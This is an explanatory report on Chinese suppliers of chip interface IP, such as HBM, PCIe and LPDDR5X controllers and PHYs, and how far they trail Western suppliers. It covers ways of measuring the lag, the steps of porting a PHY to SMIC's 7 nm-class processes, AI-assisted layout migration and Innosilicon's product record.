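# Chinese suppliers of chip interface designs and how far they trail Western ones

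## What interface blocks do and how a lag is measured

Interface IP (intellectual property) consists of pre-designed circuit blocks that move data between a chip and its memory, a host computer or another chip. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large neural networks, depend on these blocks, and most accelerator designers license them instead of designing their own. The main suppliers are two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, which also sell chip design software. US export controls have put that supply in doubt for many Chinese designers, and a group of Chinese firms now offers replacements. Estimating how far the replacements trail the originals means comparing dates, which can be those of a press release, a working test chip or the shipment of a million parts.

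### The connections around a compute die

An accelerator's compute die, the square of silicon that holds its arithmetic units, can have a different kind of link at each edge. The first edge connects to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM layers that sits a few millimetres away in the same package and holds the neural network's weights. The second connects to other dies in the package through short links, for which UCIe is the open standard. The third connects through the circuit board to the host, the general-purpose processor that sends the accelerator work over PCIe. The fourth connects to other accelerators in the same server or rack. PCIe and the accelerator links both use a SerDes (serialiser-deserialiser), a circuit that turns parallel data into a fast serial stream and back.

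The Rebel100, an accelerator from the South Korean company Rebellions, has most of this layout. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) describes four compute dies joined by UCIe, an HBM3E memory stack for each die, and two sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 links to hosts. Rebellions' product page, *Rebel100*, lists bandwidths of 4.8 TB/s for the memory and 1 TB/s for each UCIe channel.

These circuits take up a good part of the chip. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes Occamy, an open-source research accelerator from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna. The HBM interface fills 25% of each compute die and the die-to-die link fills 11%, compared with 39% for the compute clusters. The team published its own processor logic and built its own fully digital die-to-die link, which carries 64 Gb/s (8 GB/s), a small fraction of what one Rebellions channel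 carries. Despite its commitment to openness, the team bought the HBM interface from Rambus, a commercial supplier.

### Controller and PHY, soft and hard

An interface has two halves, a digital controller and an analogue and mixed-signal PHY (short for physical layer). The controller runs the protocol. It orders reads and writes, forms packets, checks them for errors and requests a repeat of any that arrive damaged. The PHY drives voltages onto the wires and recovers bits from the signals it receives.

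The signal that reaches a receiver can be very faint. When Cadence (2021) announced a PHY for PCIe 6.0, it reported that the receiver on its test chip could recover data after a channel loss of more than 35 decibels, which leaves less than 2% of the original voltage swing. PCIe 6.0 also uses PAM4 signalling, with four voltage levels instead of two, so the receiver has to distinguish four levels within that reduced swing 32 billion times a second. Memory PHYs have a different problem, because the chip and the DRAM must adjust the timing of their signals to each other before they can exchange data reliably. Arm calls this procedure training.

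Suppliers generally sell controllers as soft IP and sell SerDes and the PHYs for DDR memory and PCIe as hard IP, as AnySilicon explains. Soft IP is source code that isn't tied to any manufacturing process. Hard IP is a finished layout for one process at one foundry (a contract chipmaker).

That difference determines how fast a designer can replace a lost supplier. To move a controller to a new process, an engineer runs the source code through synthesis software, which rebuilds the same logic from the new foundry's standard gates. The gates may be slower or larger, so the engineer has to check the timing again, but simulation can catch most mistakes before anyone pays for a wafer. A PHY is harder to move because its behaviour depends on the gain, noise and capacitance of individual transistors and wires, which all change with the process. To port a PHY, as this work is called, its designers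 need the foundry's process design kit (the device models and layout rules). They must then redraw the circuit, have a test chip made and measure it, and repeat these steps if the results are poor.

A designer can also replace one half and keep the other, at least for memory, because an industry specification called DFI fixes the signals that pass between a memory controller and its PHY. The two halves often come from different companies, as Synopsys' *Mastering DDR-PHY Interoperability via DFI* (2016) notes, and even within one company different engineers tend to build them. The current version also covers HBM4, the newest memory generation, according to Sharma's *DFI 6.0 Key Highlights of the Latest DFI Specification* (2026). Mixing suppliers has not always gone smoothly. Arm says earlier versions left the requirements for training incomplete or ambiguous. Still, the controller is the easier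 half to replace, so a Chinese firm's claim to offer "HBM3 IP" is hard to assess until the firm specifies which half it means and, for a PHY, which process.

### Two bandwidth sums

One formula gives the raw bandwidth of any of these links:

bandwidth (GB/s) = number of data wires or lanes × rate of each (Gb/s) × coding efficiency ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Coding efficiency is the share of transmitted bits that carry data rather than the link's own framing.

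An HBM3 stack has a 1,024-bit data interface, split into 16 channels of 64 bits, according to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*. Each pin runs at up to 6.4 Gb/s, and framing takes up none of that bandwidth, so the stack's peak bandwidth is 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s. The standards body JEDEC gives the same figure in a release carried by Design & Reuse. HBM4 doubles the width to 2,048 bits and raises the rate per pin to 8 Gb/s, which gives the 2 TB/s that Semiconductor Digest reports.

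A PCIe 5.0 link with sixteen lanes (written "x16") runs each lane at 32 GT/s, or 32 billion one-bit transfers a second. Two bits in every 130 are framing, so the link carries 16 × 32 × (128 ÷ 130) ÷ 8 = 63 GB/s in each direction, which AnandTech (2022) rounds to about 64. Packet headers use some of this bandwidth, as Synopsys' *Accelerating 32 GT/s PCIe 5.0 Designs* notes, so software gets less than 63 GB/s.

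The memory stack moves thirteen times as much data as the host link, although each PCIe lane is five times as fast as an HBM3 pin. HBM can use a thousand wires because the stack sits right beside the die, while PCIe has to cross a circuit board over only a few wires. Their PHYs are hard to build for different reasons, so a supplier that has mastered one has not necessarily mastered the other.

Published bandwidth figures are not always directly comparable. When PCI-SIG, the body that governs PCIe, introduced version 5.0, its release gave "up to 128 GB/s" for an x16 link, which adds both directions together. Lockwood's *PCIe Gen6* notes the same practice in material on version 6.0. If one supplier quotes 128 GB/s and another quotes 63 GB/s for one direction, identical links appear to differ by a factor of two. The label "HBM3" also covers a range of speeds, since 6.4 Gb/s per pin is the standard's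 maximum. A PHY that reached only 4.8 Gb/s per pin would deliver 614 GB/s, so a date for "first HBM3" should include the speed.

### A ladder of evidence

Claims about interface IP refer to one of six successive stages: announcement, tape-out, proof in silicon, passing compliance or interoperability tests, licensing to a customer, and volume shipment.

An announcement shows that a company intends to sell something. The achievement it reports may be real but still fall short of a working chip. For example, the Israeli firm proteanTecs (2023) announced that its monitoring block for die-to-die links had passed the pre-silicon stage of a foundry's quality programme, a stage that requires no manufactured chip.

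A tape-out is when the designer sends a finished layout to the foundry. It shows that a design exists, but not that it works. In the industry survey behind Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who build custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rate for interface blocks may well be better, because those figures cover whole chips, with processors and firmware that a PHY test chip does not contain. But it would have to be much better before a tape-out could count as proof that a design works.

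A block is silicon-proven when a foundry has made it on a named process and measurements have shown that it meets its specification. McLellan (2014), in *Granite River Labs and TSMC Expand Agreement*, lists the seven steps of TSMC9000, the assessment programme run by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. The first three are reviews of the layout and design and involve no manufacturing. The next two are measurements on a test chip and on "split lots", wafers on which the foundry deliberately varies the process to imitate the spread of normal production. TSMC's test laboratory then audits the results, and the last step is volume production. A supplier may call a block "silicon-proven" after one good test chip or after all seven steps. TSMC states that it does not promise that silicon-verified IP will work in a given design. The term also applies only to the named process, so a PHY proven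 at TSMC remains unproven at SMIC, mainland China's leading foundry, until someone makes and measures it there.

For PCIe compliance testing, engineers take their hardware to a PCI-SIG workshop, plug it into other companies' machines, and run a fixed set of electrical and protocol tests known as the Gold Suite. Products that pass go on a public Integrators List. The controller and the PHY have to work together in a physical device, so a firm that makes only one of them needs a partner (Synopsys, 2023). No supplier can pass before PCI-SIG holds its first official event for a new version of the standard. PCIe 5.0 was released in 2019, but its first compliance event took place in April 2022, when Cadence's designs passed on three TSMC processes (Cadence, 2022). Early suppliers had to wait for that event and later ones did not, so a lag measured from compliance dates will tend to look shorter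 than one measured from working silicon.

The wait between tape-out and official testing can be long. Cadence taped out a combined PCIe 6.0 controller and PHY on TSMC's N5 process in July 2021, years before the first official PCIe 6.0 event. I-Connect007 reported that the Cadence block that passed at that event was a later one on the N3 process.

A licence shows that a buyer is relying on the block for a product. According to the same I-Connect007 report, Positron AI licensed Cadence's PCIe 6.0 SerDes for an inference accelerator. But customers can sign before the silicon is ready, so a licence can come before any measurements. Without measurements, it shows little more than the buyer's confidence.

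Volume shipment is the strongest evidence, and company accounts sometimes show it. HKEXnews' *行業概覽* ("Industry Overview"), a chapter of the April 2026 draft prospectus of the Chinese IP supplier VeriSilicon, separates licence fees, which customers pay up front for access, from royalties, which rise with the number of chips they make. Royalties from a block therefore show that somebody is manufacturing it. The chapter also argues that IP becomes reliable through use in many chips and on many processes. VeriSilicon has an interest in this argument, which favours established suppliers, but the reasoning is sound because every new chip is another chance to find a fault.

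Marketing copy often combines blocks at different stages of development. The Chinese supplier Innosilicon has described one family of blocks as in volume production and "proven in multiple foundries" on processes from 10 nm to 5 nm, without naming the foundries, while its 112G SerDes was still in development. Comparing suppliers by date therefore requires checking the stage of each block separately.

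### Three lags

The lag at a given rung is the date of the first Chinese case minus the date of the first Western one. Three versions of this measure are useful.

- The standard lag compares the first Western and the first Chinese block for the same standard, on any process.
- The domestic-process lag counts only Chinese blocks proven on a process inside mainland China.
- The product lag compares the first Western and the first Chinese accelerator to ship with the same interface generation.

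The domestic-process lag cannot be shorter than the standard lag at the same rung, because fewer Chinese blocks count toward it. The product lag can be shorter than either. For example, a Chinese company might license a Western PHY, have its accelerator made in Taiwan and ship it soon after its American rivals. The short product lag would then reflect access to foreign designs and manufacturing.

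An invented example shows how the choice of dates changes the answer. Suppose the record for some interface standard, as of December 2026, looks like this:

| Rung | First Western block | First Chinese block | Standard lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2018 | January 2024 | 6 years |
| Taped out | January 2019 | July 2025 | 6.5 years |
| Silicon-proven | January 2020 | no date | at least 6.9 years |
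| Shipping in volume | January 2023 | no date | at least 3.9 years |

Comparing products at different stages distorts the lag. The gap at the same stage is six years or more, but comparing the Chinese announcement of January 2024 with the Western volume product of January 2023 gives a gap of only one year. Comparing a Western announcement with a Chinese volume product makes the lag look too long.

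Where the Chinese date is missing, subtracting the Western date from today's date gives only a lower bound on the lag, which grows by a month every month. The 3.9 years in the bottom row means that Western volume shipments began 3.9 years ago and no Chinese ones have followed. It does not show that China is catching up in production. If the Chinese tape-out in the table went to a foundry in Taiwan, the domestic-process lag has no Chinese date at any manufacturing stage, and its lower bound at tape-out is already 7.9 years.

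These bounds assume that a firm will announce each rung it reaches. That is a fair assumption for a supplier looking for customers, but a weaker one for companies on the US Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence. Those companies have reason to keep quiet about who manufactures their chips, so they may have finished a block without announcing it, and their true lag may be shorter than the bound.

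## Moving a PHY to a SMIC process, step by step

Suppose a supplier has an LPDDR5X PHY that works on TSMC's 7 nm process, and a customer wants it on N+2, the second generation of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. LPDDR5X is the low-power DRAM used in phones and some AI accelerators, and the PHY exchanges data with it at 8.533 billion bits a second per data pin. Porting the PHY should take roughly 17 to 36 months if the first test chip works, and 26 to 54 months if a second is needed. Porting an HBM3 PHY involves the same steps, but packaging and testing are harder.

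### What SMIC offers outside designers

SMIC used to publicise its support for outside blocks. When SMIC (2014) opened its 28 nm process to shared test wafers, it announced that more than 100 blocks from its own team and other suppliers were ready. Catalogues list interface blocks for 28 nm and 14 nm, but their speeds are modest. Design & Reuse's *16G Serdes in SMIC 28HKCP* lists a 16 Gb/s SerDes at 28 nm. At 14 nm, Design & Reuse's *8G 多协议 Serdes IP,在 SMIC 14SF+ 中经过硅验证* ("8G multi-protocol SerDes IP, silicon-proven in SMIC 14SF+") describes a block that runs at a quarter of the speed of a PCIe 5.0 lane. "Silicon-proven" is the seller's own label, and such entries give no measurements to support it.

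Most of the public evidence on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes comes from chip teardowns. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reported that SMIC had quietly begun mass production of a 7 nm process, which it called N+2. Almost four years later, SemiAnalysis' own teardown laboratory called the same process N+1. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* identified N+2 in a phone processor in 2023. It was the first Chinese process of its class in which TechInsights had found embedded SRAM, the on-chip memory that any complete processor needs. A third generation, N+3, followed in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. SMIC had published no roadmap for these processes, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

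There also appears to be no public list of PDK versions, approved IP suppliers or shared wafer runs for N+2. A supplier has to ask SMIC, and only the two companies know the terms.

The Kirin 9030 shows that an LPDDR5X interface can work on N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the SemiAnalysis laboratory found the chip packaged with LPDDR5X memory rated for 9,600 Mb/s per pin. But Huawei designs its own chips and works unusually closely with SMIC, so its success is weak evidence of how easily an outside supplier could get the same help.

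Academic papers fill little of the gap, because it is hard to find any that report measurements of a SerDes or memory PHY on a named SMIC 7 nm-class process. *A 112 Gbps DSP-based PAM4 SerDes receiver* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a Zhejiang University design in "7 nm FinFET", a label that fits TSMC's process as well as SMIC's.

The teardown allows a comparison of dimensions. TSMC's N6 is a refinement of its 7 nm process and didn't shrink the pitches directly, so it can stand in for the PHY's original process. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentages by which STEEL Team and colleagues say N+3 shrank.

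| Dimension (nm) | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Standard cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of lowest metal layer (M0) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of next metal layer (M1) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Pitch of the layer above (M2) | 42 | 40 | 40 |

N+3 has a slightly higher logic density than N6, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million. It may still be the wrong target for a supplier that wants accelerator customers. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields on chips much larger than a phone processor. The STEEL teardown treats it as more plausible that SMIC's progress will reach AI accelerators. A supplier that picks N+2 will have to port the PHY again if its customers later move to N+3, because nearly every dimension that matters to a hand-drawn layout differs between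 the two processes.

SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction, according to the same teardown. That could eventually let a second factory make a ported PHY, although the supplier would have to prove the block again there.

### Models, cells and memories

The supplier first gets access to SMIC's process design kit (PDK). It keeps the specifications, circuit diagrams, test programs and training firmware from the TSMC version, but it can't reuse TSMC's device models or layout rules.

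Immature models can ruin a design that looks good in simulation. A foundry fits its models to measured transistors, but early in a process's life it has measured few wafers and is still changing the recipe. Digital logic can tolerate an error of several percent in a transistor's current, but an analogue bias circuit may not. Innosilicon (2020), which worked on N+1 while the process had "yet to mature", reported several rounds of test iterations and tens of millions of yuan in design optimisation for its first tape-out. N+2 has been in production since 2023, so its models should be better, but those production chips came mainly from a phone maker with its own design teams.

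A transistor's behaviour also depends on what is next to it. On N+3, SMIC separates neighbouring cells with a narrow "single diffusion break", which saves space but shifts the electrical characteristics of nearby transistors. TSMC does the same on N6. The PDK has to model this shift accurately, or transistors that match in the simulator won't match on the chip.

The team then needs libraries of logic cells and memories, because a memory PHY contains a good deal of logic and often a small processor with its own SRAM to run the training firmware. On TSMC's process, the supplier could buy these from a Western vendor. One package of such libraries, Duet, covers TSMC processes down to N4P but SMIC processes only at 65 and 40 nm, according to Design & Reuse's *SC7MC ECO Kit*. The free libraries that Synopsys offers for SMIC also stop at 40 nm. For N+2, the supplier therefore depends on SMIC, a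 Chinese library vendor or its own engineers.

The available cells may be too weak for the fastest logic. TSMC offers a dense N6 library with two fins (the vertical slivers of silicon that carry current) per transistor and a faster one with three. The teardown found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030. If N+2 is similarly limited, the engineers will have to draw custom gates for the circuits next to the pins, where data runs at full speed. They also need new input/output cells, whose thicker transistors tolerate the memory's supply voltages.

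### Redesigning the circuits

At 8,533 Mb/s each bit lasts 117 picoseconds, and every timing error in the PHY and the memory has to fit inside that window.

The phase-locked loop multiplies a slow reference clock up to the speed of the data. Its architecture and stability equations carry over to the SMIC process, but its oscillator has to be redesigned because the frequency depends on transistor speed and wire capacitance. The tuning range has to include the target frequency on both the slowest and fastest wafers. If the oscillator simulates well but runs 15% slow in silicon, the loop may never lock at full speed.

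The clock then travels through a chain of buffers to every pin. If the chain takes 400 ps and slows by 1% when the supply voltage dips, the edge arrives 4 ps late, which is more than 3% of the bit time. A slower process increases the chain's delay and therefore the error, so the engineers resize the buffers and often add a voltage regulator to reduce noise on their supply.

The transmitter has to match the resistance of the line. In a common design, it consists of identical 240-ohm legs, so switching on six in parallel gives 40 ohms, and a calibration circuit trims the legs against a precise external resistor. This design still works on the new process, but the transistors need new sizes, and a FinFET transistor must have a whole number of fins. If each fin on the new process carries 10% less current, a transistor that had 20 fins needs 22.2 to carry the same current. The designer has to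 choose 22 or 23, then check how the extra capacitance affects the signal.

Random variation causes the most trouble in the receiver. Two transistors drawn identically differ slightly in threshold voltage, and the standard deviation of that difference follows Pelgrom's law:

σ(ΔV) = A ÷ √(W × L)

W and L are the transistor's width and length, and A is a constant of the process. If A is 30% larger on the new process, the transistor needs 1.3² = 1.69 times the area to keep the mismatch the same. Larger transistors have more capacitance and switch more slowly, so designers usually keep them small and correct the offset digitally, which needs more circuitry and another calibration step.

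Many receivers also contain a decision-feedback equaliser, which subtracts the interference left by earlier bits from the current one. It has to decide each bit and feed the result back before the next arrives, within 117 ps. A comparator that was fast enough at TSMC may be too slow on N+2. Engineers can then design the circuit to compute a result for both possible values of the previous bit and select the right one once that bit is known. This solves the timing problem but requires more comparators, power and area. The problem is easier to manage in an HBM3 PHY, because its wires are only a few millimetres long and distort the signal much less.

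### Layout, protection and simulation

Automatic tools place and route digital logic, but engineers still draw much of a PHY by hand. They improve the layout largely by trial and error, according to *OSIRIS* (2026), a project to generate training data for layout tools.

At the pitches in the table, an array of 100 gates grows from 5.7 micrometres wide on N6 (57 nm) to 6.3 micrometres on N+2 (63 nm). N6 has one M1 wire position for each gate, so a wire can sit in the same place over every transistor in the array. N+2 has three positions for every two gates, which gives more room for wiring but breaks that pattern. The engineers have to find a new pattern that keeps matched transistors in identical surroundings.

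The upper metal layers can also be a problem. Chips on the same process can have different metal stacks, and the PHY has to use the one the customer chose for the whole chip. If the old design needed a thick metal layer for an inductor, or a special capacitor layer to steady the supply voltage, and the new stack lacks it, the team has to rework the circuit.

Each pin also needs protection against electrostatic discharge, which can destroy a transistor during handling. Diodes and clamps carry the surge to the supply rails, but they also add capacitance during normal operation. An extra 100 femtofarads on a 40-ohm line adds a time constant of 4 ps. The protection strategy can be reused on the new process, but the device sizes can't, and ordinary circuit simulation predicts device failure poorly. Without discharge measurements from N+2, a cautious team makes the clamps larger and gives up some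 speed.

Finally, software extracts the stray resistance and capacitance from the finished layout, and the engineers simulate everything again. They normally cover five process corners: typical, all transistors fast, all slow, and the two mixed cases. At three voltages and three temperatures, that makes 45 conditions for each mode of the PHY. If the design fails in any of them, the engineers change the layout and repeat the extraction. They can reuse their old test benches, so this work is quicker than it was the first time.

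### Test wafers and measurement

A test chip is usually made on a shuttle, a wafer run whose cost several customers share. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026), a calendar for users of a European access programme, gives an idea of the timing. In January it listed dates for only one 7 nm run. Customers had to reserve a place by 23 December for a tape-out on 7 April, and could expect chips four months later, around 6 August. The 16 nm process had six runs in the year, with chips expected about three months after tape-out. Wafers with deliberately shifted process corners take longer, and customers whose chips include third-party IP have to submit their layouts two weeks earlier.

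N+2 may have fewer or more runs than that, but SMIC's wafers are clearly in demand. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity across all its processes in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls the shortage of 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. By November, SMIC was adjusting how it allocated capacity because Chinese demand had outgrown the rest, its co-chief executive told reporters in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). SMIC has a reason to keep some room for test chips, since customers can't order production wafers for designs that lack a working PHY, but a small IP supplier is still competing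 with buyers of whole wafers.

Once the chips arrive, the engineers check the supplies and the clock, run the training firmware and raise the speed step by step. Then they repeat the measurements across voltage, temperature and wafers from different process corners. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10¹², a tester needs about 3 × 10¹² bits without an error, which takes six minutes on one pin. Showing that it is below one in 10¹⁶ would take 41 days. For very low error rates, engineers therefore measure how far they can shift the timing and voltage before errors appear, and extrapolate from that margin.

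Reliability tests take longer still. They are needed because a PHY that works in its first week can drift out of specification as its transistors age. After the N+1 tape-out, CnTechPost's *SMIC achieves breakthrough in 7nm process* (2020) cited experts who said that mass production needs a lot of data and repeated testing on how devices degrade.

The PHY also has to work with memory from more than one manufacturer. This is manageable for LPDDR5X, because phone makers buy the parts in volume and China's CXMT also makes them. The teardown found both CXMT and Samsung LPDDR5X in Kirin 9030 phones.

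An HBM3 PHY is much harder to move. It connects to the memory stack through tens of thousands of microscopic solder bumps and a silicon interposer, a slab of fine wiring beneath both. New Electronics' *OPENEDGES validates its 7nm HBM3 testchip* explains that the way those bumps are assigned affects both the PHY's floorplan and the interposer's wiring, and that power has to reach the circuits vertically through densely packed signals. Engineers therefore have to plan the chip, interposer and package together. A mistake in the interposer can make a sound PHY look broken. The team also needs HBM3 stacks for testing, and the United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024.

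The customer then receives the layout, timing models, firmware and instructions for the package and board, and can put the block into a product. The old documents keep their structure, but every number in them needs checking. Noise from the customer's processor can expose faults that did not appear on a quiet test chip.

### A schedule in months

The schedule below adds up the estimated months for the steps that must be done in sequence. The low case assumes usable models, an experienced team, a shuttle slot booked in advance and memory samples in hand. The high case assumes trouble at every step.

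| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| PDK access and checks of the models | 1 | 3 |
| Cells, memories and circuit redesign | 5 | 8 |
| Layout, protection, extraction and final simulation | 3 | 5 |
| Wait for a shuttle | 0 | 4 |
| Wafer fabrication | 4 | 6 |
| Package, boards and memory samples | 1 | 4 |
| Measurement and interoperability tests | 3 | 6 |
| **Silicon-proven, first spin works** | **17** | **36** |
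| Extra time for one failed spin | 9 | 18 |
| **Silicon-proven after one failed spin** | **26** | **54** |

A failed spin adds 9 months in the low case and 18 in the high case because the team must repeat the slow steps. In the low case, the team spends three months finding and fixing the fault, four waiting for wafers, one on assembly and one repeating the measurements. In the high case, those steps take four, six, one and three months, and the team also waits four months for a slot. If half of all first spins fail, which is only an assumption, the average time rises from 17 to 21.5 months in the low case and from 36 to 45 in the high case.

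Dates from OPENEDGES, a South Korean supplier of memory interfaces, provide a check on the second half of the schedule. On 23 March 2023, the company announced that it had taped out an HBM3 controller and PHY on a 7 nm process, designed to run at up to 8.4 Gb/s per pin (OPENEDGES, 2023). Almost 16 months later, on 15 July 2024, it announced that the chip worked (OPENEDGES, 2024). The PHY had reached 6.4 Gb/s, the full speed of the HBM3 standard, within the first month of testing, and tuning later raised that to 7.2 Gb/s.

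The table gives 8 to 16 months from tape-out to the same point, so the OPENEDGES case is at the top of the range. If the wafers took about four months, as on TSMC's 7 nm shuttle, and the first tests took one, about 11 months were left for packaging, samples, tuning and any delay before the announcement. OPENEDGES didn't break the interval down, but said shuttle places and HBM3 samples were both in very short supply. Both would probably be even harder for a Chinese supplier to get.

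The case is weaker evidence about the design work, because OPENEDGES started from the HBM3 specification and had no older PHY to port. Its LPDDR line is closer to a port. The Six Semiconductor's *OPENEDGES and The Six Semi Announce Silicon Proven LPDDR5/4/4x PHY* (2021) reported working silicon on Samsung's 14 nm process in October 2021, at 6,400 Mb/s. The same engineers then built a 7 nm LPDDR5X version for 8,533 Mb/s and taped it out alongside the HBM3 chip, according to New Electronics' *The Six Semiconductor announces tape out of two 7nm test chips*. Tape-out came less than 18 months after the 14 nm report, though the engineers also raised the speed and worked on a second large project. The table allows 9 to 20 months before tape-out.

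On these figures, the Chinese supplier that announced an LPDDR5X tape-out in March 2026 would finish its measurements between November 2026 and July 2027 if the first chip worked. A product takes longer, because a customer might need 6 to 12 months to design the PHY into its own chip and another 4 to 6 months to get wafers. The customer can start before the supplier finishes testing if it accepts the risk.

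### Automated migration and AI tools

Software now does part of this job well. *ReLay* (Chu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) converts a finished analogue layout into a program that redraws it. To migrate the layout, a designer changes the one line that names the PDK. The software redraws each transistor under the new rules, then moves the shapes only as far as those rules require, keeping their left-to-right and top-to-bottom order. After migration, most of the 245 test layouts passed the rule checks and matched the original circuit. The failures came mainly from resistors and capacitors, whose layouts differ between processes, and from rules that the old process didn't have.

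The team also simulated 77 of the migrated circuits. The new layouts changed the results by a median of 3.9%, while the change of process had an effect almost ten times as large. So even if the layout is copied perfectly, engineers still have to redesign the oscillator, comparator and driver.

AI models can do some of that redesign. *AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa et al., 2026) tested six models on moving small analogue circuits from a 180 nm process to a 130 nm one. Swapping each transistor for its nearest equivalent passed only 2 of 54 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 93% of its attempts on simple circuits at the original supply voltage but no more than 22% on harder amplifiers. One amplifier stacked five transistors between the supply rails, which left too little voltage for each one when the supply fell from 1.8 to 1.2 volts. A weaker model resized the transistors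 and failed, while Opus replaced the stack with a different kind of amplifier and met every limit.

Simulation results helped the models more than extra reasoning did. With up to three attempts and a simulator's report after each, GPT-6.1-sol solved 56% of the feasible tasks and Opus solved 52%. When scored on the best of three independent attempts, they solved 30% and 32%. An engineering team could let a model run thousands of simulations, so these scores probably understate what the models can do in practice.

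Neither study involved anything like a 7 nm PHY. Both used old processes with open PDKs, and ReLay's results depend on keeping every transistor at its drawn size, which a change of FinFET process may not allow. ReLay also had the most difficulty recovering power and interface circuits, because they contain high-voltage and electrostatic-protection devices. A SMIC PDK is confidential, so a supplier may be unable to send it to an outside AI service, but this matters less now that suppliers can run capable open-weight models themselves. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight Chinese model that runs on a single Nvidia H100, completed 58% of a separate set of layout tasks with ReLay's library, compared with 5% when it wrote the geometry directly.

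If such tools halved the time for circuit redesign and layout, the schedule would shrink from 17 to 13 months in the low case and from 36 to 29.5 months in the high case. Avoiding one failed spin saves 9 to 18 months, so AI may help more by catching faults before tape-out than by drawing layouts faster. It can catch only the faults that the PDK's models are accurate enough to reveal.

Chinese design software is evidently good enough to design a chip for N+2. STEEL Team and colleagues point out that Huawei has shipped several phone processors on N+2 and N+3 while cut off from Western design tools, and those processors need clocks and memory interfaces. It is less clear whether an ordinary IP supplier can buy the same tools and get the same support from SMIC. Suppliers that are not on the US blacklist may not need Chinese tools. Washington restricted sales of design software to China more broadly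 in 2025 but lifted the restrictions in less than two months. The newest Chinese tool described in the teardown article, a prototype from Peking University, handles stacked logic dies. Public evidence that Chinese software can migrate an analogue PHY automatically is still lacking.

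## Innosilicon

Innosilicon, which announced the N+1 tape-out in 2020, has designed interface blocks since 2006 and now sells nearly every kind that an AI accelerator needs. Its newest blocks seem to be available on TSMC and Samsung processes first. The SMIC blocks with the strongest evidence support older memory standards. Catalogues also list faster SMIC blocks, but there appear to be no published measurements of them.

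Innosilicon is based in Wuhan and lists 151 products, according to Design & Reuse's *Innosilicon Technology Ltd IP Catalog*. Innosilicon (2025) reported more than 1,300 employees and over 300 customers, and Innosilicon (2026) reported over 1,000 research and development staff. The company also designs custom chips for other companies and sells its own graphics processor, Fenghua ("Fantasy" in English), which uses its memory interfaces. Neither the catalogue profile nor these statements name the company's owners.

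### The record since 2019

Almost every entry in the table is based only on Innosilicon's own statements, so the last column gives the stage the company claimed. GDDR is the memory used on graphics cards, MIPI connects cameras and displays to a processor, and UALink is an open protocol for linking accelerators.

| Date | Block | Process | Stage claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | GDDR6, 16 Gb/s | Samsung 14LPP | Silicon-proven, in volume production |
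| July 2020 | DDR4/LPDDR4 and MIPI | SMIC 14 nm | Volume production in customers' chips |
| October 2020 | Chip with unspecified blocks | SMIC N+1 | Taped out, function tests passed |
| 2020 | HBM2E | Not named | Launched; catalogued as silicon-proven at 3.6 Gb/s |
| 2021 | LPDDR5X, 10 Gb/s | 12 nm, foundry not named | Validated |
| 2022 | GDDR6X, 21 Gb/s | Not named | In production in Fenghua |
| About 2022 | HBM3/HBM2E, 7.2 Gb/s | Not named | In production testing |
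| By 2024 | HBM2E and HBM3, SMIC versions | SMIC, node not given | Catalogued |
| Undated | 32G SerDes | SMIC 7 nm class, TSMC, Samsung | Catalogued as silicon-proven |
| By April 2025 | HBM3E, 8.4 Gb/s; HBM4, 10 Gb/s | Not named | Signal images published |
| July 2025 | LPDDR5X and DDR5 | 28 and 22 nm, foundry not named | Deployed in customers' products |
| September 2025 | LPDDR6/5X, 14.4 Gb/s | TSMC N6 and N3 | Announced |
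| January 2026 | LPDDR6/5X, 14.4 Gb/s | Not named for this delivery | Licensed and delivered |
| June 2026 | UALink, 112G | Not named | Volume production and sampling |
| June 2026 | UALink, 224G | Not named | Taped out |
| August 2026 | HBM4, GDDR7, PCIe 6.0, 224G SerDes | 28 to 3 nm, foundry not named | Shown at an event |

Most of the products at Innosilicon's August 2026 event were not new. The company had offered a SerDes for PCIe 6.0 since about 2022, had an HBM4 product page by April 2025 and claimed in January 2026 to have mass-produced GDDR7. The main news was the customer, a large Korean DRAM maker that Design & Reuse's *Innosilicon's LPDDR6 Memory IP Lands at Major Korean DRAM Maker* does not name.

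Innosilicon's claims to be first need checking too. Design & Reuse's *打破内存墙!芯动科技发布全球首个GDDR6X显存技术* (2022) ("Breaking the memory wall! Innosilicon releases the world's first GDDR6X memory technology") describes an Innosilicon interface that ran at 21 Gb/s per pin, but Nvidia had been selling graphics cards with GDDR6X memory since 2020. Innosilicon may have been the first to license such an interface to others, which is a narrower achievement.

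### Blocks for SMIC

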